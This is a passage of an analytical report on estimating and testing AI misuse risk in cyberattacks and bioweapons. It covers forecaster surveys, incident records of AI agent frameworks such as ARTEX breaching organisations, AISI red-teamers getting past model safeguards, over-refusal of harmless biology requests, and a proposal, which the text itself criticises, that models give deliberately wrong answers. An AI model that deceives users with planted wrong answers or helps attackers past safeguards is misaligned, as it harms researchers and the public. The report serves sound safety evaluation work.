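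The respondents also estimated the chance that an attack or an accident, such as a laboratory leak, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After three months, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That comparison covers the same 65 people both times. The starting median for all 77 is less clear, because the text gives 0.3% but a footnote implies 0.2%. If the footnote is right, comparing all 77 at the start with the 65 at the end would show no fall. The individual changes are better evidence, because 26 people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But they had seen one another's forecasts, so they didn't change their minds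 independently.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. Given that fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%. This should be compared with 0.3%, the median when people imagined a trial in which only 5% succeeded, so the estimated risk slightly more than doubles. Comparing it with the 0.2% from the follow-up survey would overstate the increase as more than threefold.

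The risk rises less than the uplift because many outbreaks would have nothing to do with novices using AI. Suppose a share s of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed. Then

0.3% × (1 − s + 5s) = 0.7%

which gives s = 1/3. The survey allows a rough check of this, because it also asked about a trial in which half of the participants succeed, ten times as many as 5%. With s = 1/3 the risk would be 1.2%, and the median answer was 1.3%. The forecasters seem to have reasoned roughly as if a third of the danger depended on what novices can do in a laboratory.

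This finding is about the forecasters' beliefs, which are very hard to test. At 0.3% a year, one would expect an outbreak about every 330 years, and at 0.7% about every 140 years. Individual opinions also differed far more than the medians did. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The worm survey's forecasts of AI progress now look far too cautious, and these may prove too cautious as well.

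### Whether to ask for the answer directly

The most obvious weakness of SaferAI's method is that its two hacking benchmarks provide little evidence about many stages of an attack. Neither tests whether an AI model can trick an employee by email, which is the main skill in the phishing scenario. Participating experts complained that some of the tasks they had to reason from were irrelevant to the stage they were estimating. SaferAI's researchers agree that relying on these benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and they plan to add simulated networks, records of how people use AI models, and incident data.

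The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more informative because the flaws in its tasks are real, but its tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty. SaferAI can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

A more basic objection is that the multiplication may be unnecessary, because a developer could describe the AI model to experts in detail and ask them how much damage it will do. The experts could allow for things the formula leaves out. For example, attacks may become more common when they become profitable, companies may spend more on defence once they start losing money, and governments may step in if losses get very high. Critics add that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about how to combine the answers, and a risk model hides that disagreement.

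SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones lead experts to imagine different scenarios. They cite older research in which breaking a question down improved estimates. They also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single total doesn't show. But they admit that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions. They haven't compared the two methods, and they hope to use direct estimates of the total to correct the detailed ones.

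Halstead and Righetti tried both, and the results depended heavily on how they phrased the direct question. When they asked for the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI, the answers implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and $1 billion for the median superforecaster. This fits the historical record of about $1 billion a year. When they asked for the total damage from all such worms, the median expert answered $15 billion and the median superforecaster $10 billion, which Halstead and Righetti consider implausible.

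The difference may come from how people handle tiny probabilities. To estimate the total, respondents had to divide their probability between ranges of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, although Halstead and Righetti think the most a worm could plausibly do is about $150 billion. That 0.1% alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, at least as much as the whole historical average. Few people can reliably judge whether such a probability should be 0.1% or 0.01%.

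The answers to both direct questions implied similar proportional increases from AI, though. With AI at the 25% level, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm rose to 41% and the median superforecaster's to 15%, about three times their starting estimates or a little more. Expected total damage rose to $67 billion and $33 billion, or by factors of about 4.5 and 3.3. People may be better at estimating how much AI increases a risk than at estimating the risk without AI. If so, a developer could take the starting level from historical data, where they exist, and ask the experts only for the increase.

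Both methods still require someone to decide how much risk is too much. Halstead and Righetti point out that California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. The same estimate could therefore be alarming under California's threshold but irrelevant under OpenAI's.

A risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. Halstead and Righetti expect a new AI model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws to increase the danger for the first two weeks to three months, because users are slow to install updates. They expect defenders to start benefiting after about 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with versions that AI has already checked. A full-year estimate averages over these periods, so it could look acceptable even if most of the damage came in the first few weeks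 after release.

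## Comparing the estimates with recorded incidents

Mallal and colleagues could check the abacavir test because they knew which patients carried the gene variant and could count how many carriers had a reaction after taking the drug. To check a risk model the same way, researchers would need to know how many people tried to carry out an attack, which of them used AI, and how much damage they did. Investigators have some of this information for cyberattacks, but almost none for biological catastrophes.

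### Records of AI-assisted cyberattacks

During 2026 attackers increasingly moved from asking chatbots for help to running groups of AI agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). They run the agents in an agentic offensive framework, which is software that takes a goal from the attacker, splits it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to pick the next step, often against many targets at once. One framework, ARTEX, came out in July as an open-source security-testing tool, and attackers were using it by August. People still chose the targets in most documented campaigns, but *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a framework that attacked known flaws with no human input.

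Governments have published few numbers. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the FBI's warning of 5 December included no count of incidents. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" but did not separate attempted break-ins from successful ones. In Britain, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

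Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a public list called *AI Hacking Incidents*. It has 289 reported attacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly seem to have used it:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

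AI use is confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases. In the rest, it is inferred from clues such as code style, or only suspected.

Miessler warns that these are counts of published reports, not of attacks. A single announcement can change them a lot. For example, all five entries for February 2024 are state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and all five come from one announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft. The list also includes scams with cloned voices and faked video calls, which have little to do with the hacking skills that developers test.

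Insurance data include incidents whether or not anyone suspects AI was involved. Clients of Marsh, an insurance broker, reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May 2026 and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from 1.6-fold to 3.1-fold, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But one break-in at a software supplier can affect many of its customers, which makes the interval too narrow. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI, but also blamed organisations for taking longer to contain attacks.

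Edelman, however, reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable change between June and September in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. These polls don't contradict Marsh's figures, because they covered individuals rather than companies and the second one came before the October attacks.

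Figures on software flaws are also mixed. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, including over a thousand in one month in the core of the Linux operating system. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described the rise in attacks. The two reports can both be true because the attackers mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as passwords left in stored code and systems with no login protection, and did not need the newly found flaws.

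### Two documented cases

In October 2026 Microsoft described an attack by Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for IT-support companies. According to The Hacker News, its AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, which are organisations' separate areas on a cloud service. They also took over identities that let ConnectWise's applications into customers' systems. In several attacks, the group had privileged access within three hours of first targeting the organisation.

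This is good evidence that AI agents did much of the work quickly, but much weaker evidence that the group needed them. A state-aligned group can probably hire skilled hackers, and attackers were using ordinary scripts to try passwords on thousands of accounts long before AI agents existed. To measure what AI added, investigators would need to know how long similar attacks took the same group without it. ARTEX is also a framework that attackers can connect to different AI models, so a developer can't tell from the name ARTEX whether its own model was involved.

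The second case is a group of five attacks in Switzerland, the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure operators, but caused no major disruption. The Swiss agency has not named the attackers or their tools.

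These attacks show that AI agents can get into the systems of real organisations, which no test on a practice network can show. But four out of five can't be read as a success rate, because victims are more likely to notice a break-in than a failed attempt, and some of the Swiss companies reported theirs voluntarily. The rate was much lower in an October campaign where investigators could count the targets. A China-based group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, or under 5%.

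Another attacker used a framework called Cairn, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that the campaign attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies, or roughly 8%. Some successful break-ins cost only about $50, so an attacker can afford to fail often.

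### How many attacks AI adds

Evidence that attackers used AI does not show that AI caused the attack. ITPro's *'We can assume that all threat actors are using AI'* reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, now assumes all attackers use AI in some way. If he is right, AI will turn up in nearly every attack, including those that would have happened without it.

Epidemiologists deal with the same problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease are due to smoking. The share of attacks due to AI is

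f × (1 − 1 ÷ R)

where f is the share of attacks in which the attackers used AI. R is the number of attacks those attackers carried out, divided by the number they would have carried out without AI. Take the figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, and suppose attackers really did use AI in all of that 84%. If R is 1, AI caused none of the attacks. If R is 1.1 it caused 8% of them, if R is 2 it caused 42%, and if R is 5 it caused 67%. A headline about f is therefore compatible with almost any effect, and nobody has measured R.

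Investigators often don't know which model an attacker used, which makes the comparison harder. *AI Hacking Incidents* names a model in only 119 of its 289 cases. Developers can examine their own users' activity, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers also rely on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". No developer can watch what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, and resellers hide who is sending the requests. A developer could therefore truthfully report that misuse of its models had fallen while attacks as a whole increased. Google has a wider view than most developers. For its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group combined information about Gemini use with its own research and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins.

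Reporting also changes over time. Suppose attackers use AI in 500 attacks every month, and investigators recognise it in 10% of them, or 50. If investigators learn what traces to look for and start recognising 30%, they will report 150, even though the attacks haven't changed. Recognition may be improving in this way now, because the FBI and other agencies have recently told organisations how to spot ARTEX. All five Swiss cases came in within a few days, which could be because attacks surged or because people were paying more attention.

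These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers could tell them apart with the right data:

| Possible reason for a rise in reported AI-assisted attacks | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| AI lets attackers carry out more attacks | The total rises, mostly in the kinds of attack that agents do well |
| Attackers use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway | AI-assisted attacks rise, other attacks fall, and the total stays flat |
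| Investigators have become better at recognising AI | Experts who re-examine older cases find AI in those too |
| Victims report more of what happens to them | A fixed set of decoy computers records no more attacks than before |
| Organisations have become easier to attack | Attacks without AI also succeed more often |

Aguirre and colleagues, who ran RAND's trial with hackers, propose that AI developers and the security teams that track attackers build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Developers know which accounts asked for help with an attack and when, while security teams know which organisations attackers targeted and how. If they matched these records, they could see whether suspicious use of a model comes before real attacks, and how often no attack follows.

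The database would be much more useful if it also included attacks without AI and failed attempts, because without them it has no comparison group. To use made-up numbers, suppose Marsh's 48 incidents in May were 24 of a kind that AI agents do well, such as break-ins through known weaknesses, and 24 of a kind they hardly affect, such as laptop thefts. Suppose that by October there were 75 break-ins and 30 laptop thefts. General causes such as better reporting raised laptop thefts by a quarter, so they would probably have raised break-ins from 24 to 30 as well. The other 45 break-ins are the estimated effect of AI. This assumes that general causes affect both kinds equally, which researchers could check with data from earlier years.

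### Where the records bear on the risk models

Most records of cyber incidents don't include losses, so they can't yet be used to test a forecast of total damage. They do give some information about individual factors in SaferAI's risk model, such as the number of attempts per attacker. That factor wasn't the largest contributor to the increase in risk in any of the model's nine scenarios. But CISA describes attackers who use the same tactics against the same weaknesses, only faster and against more organisations at once. The NCSC likewise found that the frameworks gave attackers no new techniques but made them faster, cheaper and more thorough. Storm-0940 and the Cairn attacker each went after more than a thousand targets.

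SaferAI therefore has good reason to raise its estimates for the number of attempts, but it is unclear by how much. Companies and journalists tend to publicise the largest campaigns, so an attacker who used AI to break into one small firm may never appear in the records.

### Years without a biological catastrophe

Investigators have not traced any outbreak to someone who used AI. The misuse Anthropic has reported involved attempts at weapons research, and it is unclear how far they got. This is somewhat reassuring about the present, but it is very weak evidence about whether the risk is small or serious incidents are just too rare to have been observed.

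The median forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3% or 0.7%, depending on how many novices could do the laboratory work with AI. Suppose someone thinks the two risk levels are equally likely, and a year passes without an outbreak. The probability of such a year is 99.7% at the lower risk and 99.3% at the higher. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the higher risk is

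0.993 ÷ (0.993 + 0.997) = 49.9%

A whole year of evidence has moved the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point. A long run of quiet years also sets an upper bound on the risk. The usual 95% bound is the highest annual risk, p, at which n quiet years in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For long runs this is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Years in a row without an outbreak | Probability that the risk is 0.7% and not 0.3% | Upper bound on the annual risk |
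|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 49.0% | 26% |
| 100 | 40% | 3.0% |
| 427 | 15% | 0.7% |
| 998 | 2% | 0.3% |

It would take 427 years without an incident to bring the bound down to 0.7%. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, and AI models change every few months. Years before capable models existed are evidence about the risk without AI, so the record for today's models is still only long enough for the top rows of the table. Researchers also can't get more data by counting countries separately, because a pandemic in one country would soon affect the others.

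An outbreak would be far more informative than a quiet year. It would raise the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 70%, and it would take about 211 quiet years to bring that probability back to 50%. But investigators would first have to establish that people had caused the outbreak. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and finding out whether someone had used an AI model could be even harder.

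Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may choose ineffective measures if they act too early but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. For biological catastrophe, the incident record would become conclusive only after centuries or after a catastrophe had happened.

### Outcomes that researchers could observe sooner

Researchers can learn faster from more frequent events that occur earlier on the path to harm. For biology, these include blocked orders for dangerous DNA, accounts that developers close because of weapons research, and arrests of people preparing an attack. Suppose suppliers block 40 suspicious orders in one year and 80 in the next. If the orders were independent, a difference that large would almost never arise by chance, so researchers could detect a doubling within a year or two instead of waiting centuries.

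Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate outcome, and they have learned to be careful with it because improving a surrogate does not always improve the outcome it predicts. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that certain of these drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died more often than patients who took a placebo.

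Several of the available cyber measures could mislead in similar ways. Between June and November 2026, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were counted as exposed on the internet, but security researchers run such panels too, and careful attackers hide theirs. The Swiss agency reported that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October, but this doesn't measure the number of victims. A rise in the number of software flaws that companies fix could even be mistaken for growing danger when the cause is defenders using AI well.

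Speed is a more promising measure, because a faster attacker leaves defenders less time to respond. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on an internet provider in which intruders planted malicious code on three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the intruders to the framework CyberStrikeAI. But the NCSC finds that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. If attackers get faster but easier to catch, the damage may not increase.

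For cyberattacks, researchers can test a surrogate before they rely on it, for example by checking whether insurance losses are higher in months when intruders move faster and fall when defenders slow them down. Researchers can't do this for pandemics. A rise in blocked DNA orders might mean more would-be attackers, but it might also mean more biology students or stricter screening, and a fall might mean that dangerous buyers had found a supplier that doesn't screen. Investigators can learn more by following up individual orders to find out who placed them, why, and whether an AI model helped. Confirmed attempts to make a weapon are much closer to the harm than blocked orders are, but there will be far fewer to count.

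## Testing whether the response reduces risk

A response to a dangerous AI model can work as designed and still not reduce harm, just as some drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats without saving lives. Suppose a developer correctly finds that its model helps people break into company networks, and trains the model to refuse such requests. Some attackers may give up, but others may keep trying until they get an answer, or switch to a model whose developer doesn't watch for misuse. The refusals may also stop a hospital's security team from using the model to find weaknesses in its own network. The developer therefore still needs evidence that the refusals reduce harm.

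Developers have six main responses:

| Response | Evidence that it works | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | How often determined users still get a useful answer, and how often harmless requests fail | Scientists and security workers whose questions look dangerous |
| Account checks and bans | How many false identities get through, and how soon banned users return | People without an employer or university to vouch for them |
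| Restricted access | Whether outsiders get in, whether approved users misuse the model, and what rejected applicants use instead | Small organisations |
| Delay | How much defenders fix before similar models reach attackers | Everyone who would have used the model in the meantime |
| Protection of model weights (the parameters that make up the model) | Whether hired testers can steal them | Researchers who need to study the model from the inside |
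| Help for defenders | Whether fixes reach users, and whether fewer attacks then succeed | Organisations outside the programme |

Developers usually combine several safeguards. If three safeguards fail independently and each lets through 20% of dangerous requests, only 0.8% get past all three. But a request that gets past one filter is more likely to get past the next, so testers have to attack the whole combination. The Frontier Model Forum says many of the safeguards it lists against cyberattacks need more research to show that they work.

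### What refusals did in the two trials

In RAND's hacking trial, half of the about 79 participants with AI (about 39 people) had a model refuse a request. Aguirre and colleagues report that 40% of those (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient.

Refusals therefore slowed some people down, but we can't tell from the trial how many attacks they would prevent, because it had no group using the same models without safeguards. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, so even perfect refusals could hardly have lowered the success rate on those.

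In the study of novices doing biology tasks on a computer, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting the information despite safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards barely reduce misuse in realistic situations.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. AI annotators read the participants' comments, and the 89.6% includes everyone who gave no sign of difficulty. That would include people who never mentioned safeguards, even if they never asked for anything a model would refuse. Some of the questions came from general benchmarks, and there is little reason for a safeguard to block them. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had strengthened its biology safeguards.

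The participants could also use several models, so they could try another after a refusal. This makes the study a poor test of any single model's safeguards but a fairly realistic picture of what a user with several models can do.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This policy would be dangerous in biology, because a vaccine researcher misclassified as an attacker would get the same wrong answer and wouldn't know to check it.

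### What expert testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute employs people to pose as attackers and look for ways past safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they succeeded on every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

But the safeguards on some models had become much harder to get past. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get dangerous biology answers from the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to get them from the second. That is about 40 times as long, though this compares only two models.

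Seven hours is very little for a state or a criminal gang, but AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. A real attacker might also lose their account during those hours. But only one person has to find a way past the safeguards if they then share it with everyone else. Evaluators should therefore report how long the developer takes to notice and fix a weakness, as well as how long an expert takes to find one.

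The improvement was greatest in biology and much smaller for other kinds of misuse and for some developers. More capable models were not clearly better protected. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into safeguards. A good result for one company's biology filter is therefore no evidence about its cyber filter or a competitor's filters.

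Results from 2026 are similarly uneven. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In simulated tests, simple attacks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards.

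Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, other testers found much the same with other Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. A joint test by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the safeguards of another model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

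A report of zero successful attacks should also give the number of attempts. If a tester makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The attacks have to be as good as those a real attacker would use, because a system that resists simple attacks may still fail against experts. AISI found that experts eventually got past every system they tested.

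Independent evidence may become harder to get. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. AISI has since published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it ran the tests with the usual cyber safeguards off, so the tests measured what the model could do and not how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

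### When users can switch to another model

Substitution limits what any single developer can achieve, because someone who can't get help from one model can turn to another. Open-weight models are the most obvious substitutes, because users can remove their safeguards once the weights are published. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, and *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks this was a first for a Chinese developer. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the first two and cheaply undo the third.

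How much substitution matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. AISI made a similar comparison for cyber skills in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI has measured both the general and cyber gaps, and its cyber estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

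| Estimate | Date (2026) | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months, on average since January |
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | General | 93 days for the best model, 177 for the best American one |

These figures don't show whether the cyber gap is growing or shrinking, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. The gap also widens every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. That release came after Epoch AI's October estimate, so the cyber gap may have changed since.

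Small differences in score can also move the estimate by a month or more. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160, between the scores of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

A model can be close behind overall and still be a poor substitute in a particular attack. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. But when UK AISI / CAISI asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe result. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the best publicly released models.

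An older or weaker model may be enough for an easier attack. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that solved every challenge from RAND's trial, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks four months later. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Refusals by Opus 4.6 may therefore do little to stop that kind of attack now, though they could have done more in the spring.

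Some people won't switch even when they could. They may not know which model to use, lack the computers to run it, or decide it isn't worth the trouble. The share who do switch is probably the least certain quantity in this calculation, and it is likely to be higher for a criminal gang than for a curious teenager.

### Whether delay gives defenders enough time

Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that nobody can keep such capabilities away from attackers any longer. It interprets a warning from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as making the same point.

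The usual reply is that a delay has value if defenders use it. AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". Suppose a new model lets attackers do a certain amount of damage each month, and that defenders with access halve the remaining damage every h months. If defenders get the model L months before attackers do, the share of the total damage that they avoid is

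1 − 2^(−L ÷ h)

| Defenders' lead | Damage halves every 3 months | Damage halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 16% |
| 6.5 months | 78% | 31% |

If defenders do nothing, the delay only postpones the damage. The calculation assumes that attackers get no similar help before the lead ends, and the halving times are made up. The slower halving time may be more realistic for old software that companies rarely replace. In their work on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti expected defenders to start benefiting only after about 6 to 12 months.

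Mythos Preview is the best-known test of this idea. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues also consider strong at building complete attacks, arrived within about five months.

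The 10,000 vulnerabilities show that defenders used their lead, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users have the fix. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six recent releases, and the attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A programme that finds thousands of flaws may therefore create thousands of short periods when attackers can work from a fix that users don't yet have, unless software makers also deliver fixes faster.

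Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the restriction averted a disaster. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities and an increase in reported hacks followed, which people called Black October. Lambert still largely holds the original view, but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

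A quiet September could mean that the danger was smaller than people feared, or that defenders fixed the worst flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. The October disclosures are just as ambiguous, because a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. To measure what the restriction achieved, researchers would have to know how many of the 10,000 flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

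### False alarms and who pays for them

Nearly everyone who asks a model about viruses or software flaws has a good reason, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests. If one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones in every ten million, or about 526 harmless requests for each malicious one.

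Actual filters can be much stricter. In early October, the Anthropic model whose BioTIER results later changed was still refusing most of the harmless biology requests. SecureBio chose these requests to test the boundary between safe and dangerous. Ordinary users will therefore see fewer refusals, but scientists who work near that boundary may be the people a pandemic response needs most.

In cybersecurity, the same request can come from an attacker or from an employee testing the company's own defences. RAND's participants had permission to attack practice systems, so every refusal was in a sense a false alarm, but the refusals are also evidence that the safeguards could slow down an attacker.

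Vetting users can reduce false alarms, but it creates other problems. The Frontier Model Forum points out that small organisations may not have the staff to meet strict requirements, that applicants can fabricate credentials, and that approved organisations can have dishonest employees. A large bank will probably pass the vetting, while a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not. If those who don't pass are slower to find security flaws in their own systems or software, the restriction has made some attacks easier.

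Keeping weights private also has disadvantages. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending their data to anyone, that no company can withdraw an open-weight model they rely on, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. A developer that restricts access loses some customers, but most of these disadvantages affect other people.

### A worked example of net benefit

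These quantities fit into one formula:

net benefit = H × e × (1 − s × q) − C

H is the yearly harm attackers would add by using the model without the safeguard. The safeguard's effectiveness, e, is the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent if no other model existed. The share of blocked attackers who switch to another model is s, and q is how much of the original model's help they get from the other model. C is the safeguard's yearly cost.

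In this made-up example, H is $200 million. The broad filter costs $50 million: $30 million in lost legitimate work, $15 million in extra damage to small firms that can't use the model for defence, and $5 million to run it.

| Case | Effectiveness (e) | Attackers who switch (s) | Quality of the substitute (q) | Harm avoided | Cost (C) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter, poor substitute | 60% | 20% | 50% | $108 million | $50 million | $58 million |
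| Broad filter, fairly good substitute | 60% | 50% | 80% | $72 million | $50 million | $22 million |
| Broad filter, nearly equal substitute | 60% | 90% | 90% | $23 million | $50 million | −$27 million |
| Narrow filter, nearly equal substitute | 50% | 90% | 90% | $19 million | $15 million | $4 million |

The broad filter blocks attackers equally often in the first three rows, so a developer that measured only this would see no difference between them. As open-weight models catch up, a developer could move from the first row to the third within months without changing anything. The filter in the last row blocks fewer attackers but is worth keeping because it interferes with so little legitimate work.

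A safeguard that stops only some misuse may still be worthwhile if the possible harm is a pandemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a fivefold uplift for novices added 0.4 percentage points to the median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk. If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, and one model is responsible for the whole increase, H is $4 billion a year. With the third row's effectiveness and substitution, the filter would still avoid about $456 million in expected harm, far more than its cost in this example. But H now depends on estimates from forecasters who disagreed enormously, so the result is no more reliable than those estimates.

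### How to test a response directly

A trial could measure effectiveness and substitution together if it varied the safeguards instead of only the access to AI. Researchers would give people a harmless task, such as breaking into a practice network, and have the developer apply the same safeguards as it would to a real attack. They would then randomly assign people to four groups. The results here are made up:

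| Group | Complete the attack |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10% |
| Model without safeguards | 50% |
| Model with safeguards, no other model | 20% |
| Model with safeguards, free to use any other model | 40% |

Without safeguards, the model adds 40 percentage points. The safeguards remove 30 of those points (75%) when people cannot switch to a substitute, but only 10 (25%) when they can. Substitution therefore undoes two thirds of the benefit, which a trial with only the first three groups would have missed.

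The fourth group makes the trial much more expensive. The statistical power formula used to plan Active Site's trial gives about 42 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 20%, and about 420 per group for the difference between 50% and 40%. AI agents could repeat the task cheaply, but they wouldn't show how many people get frustrated and give up.

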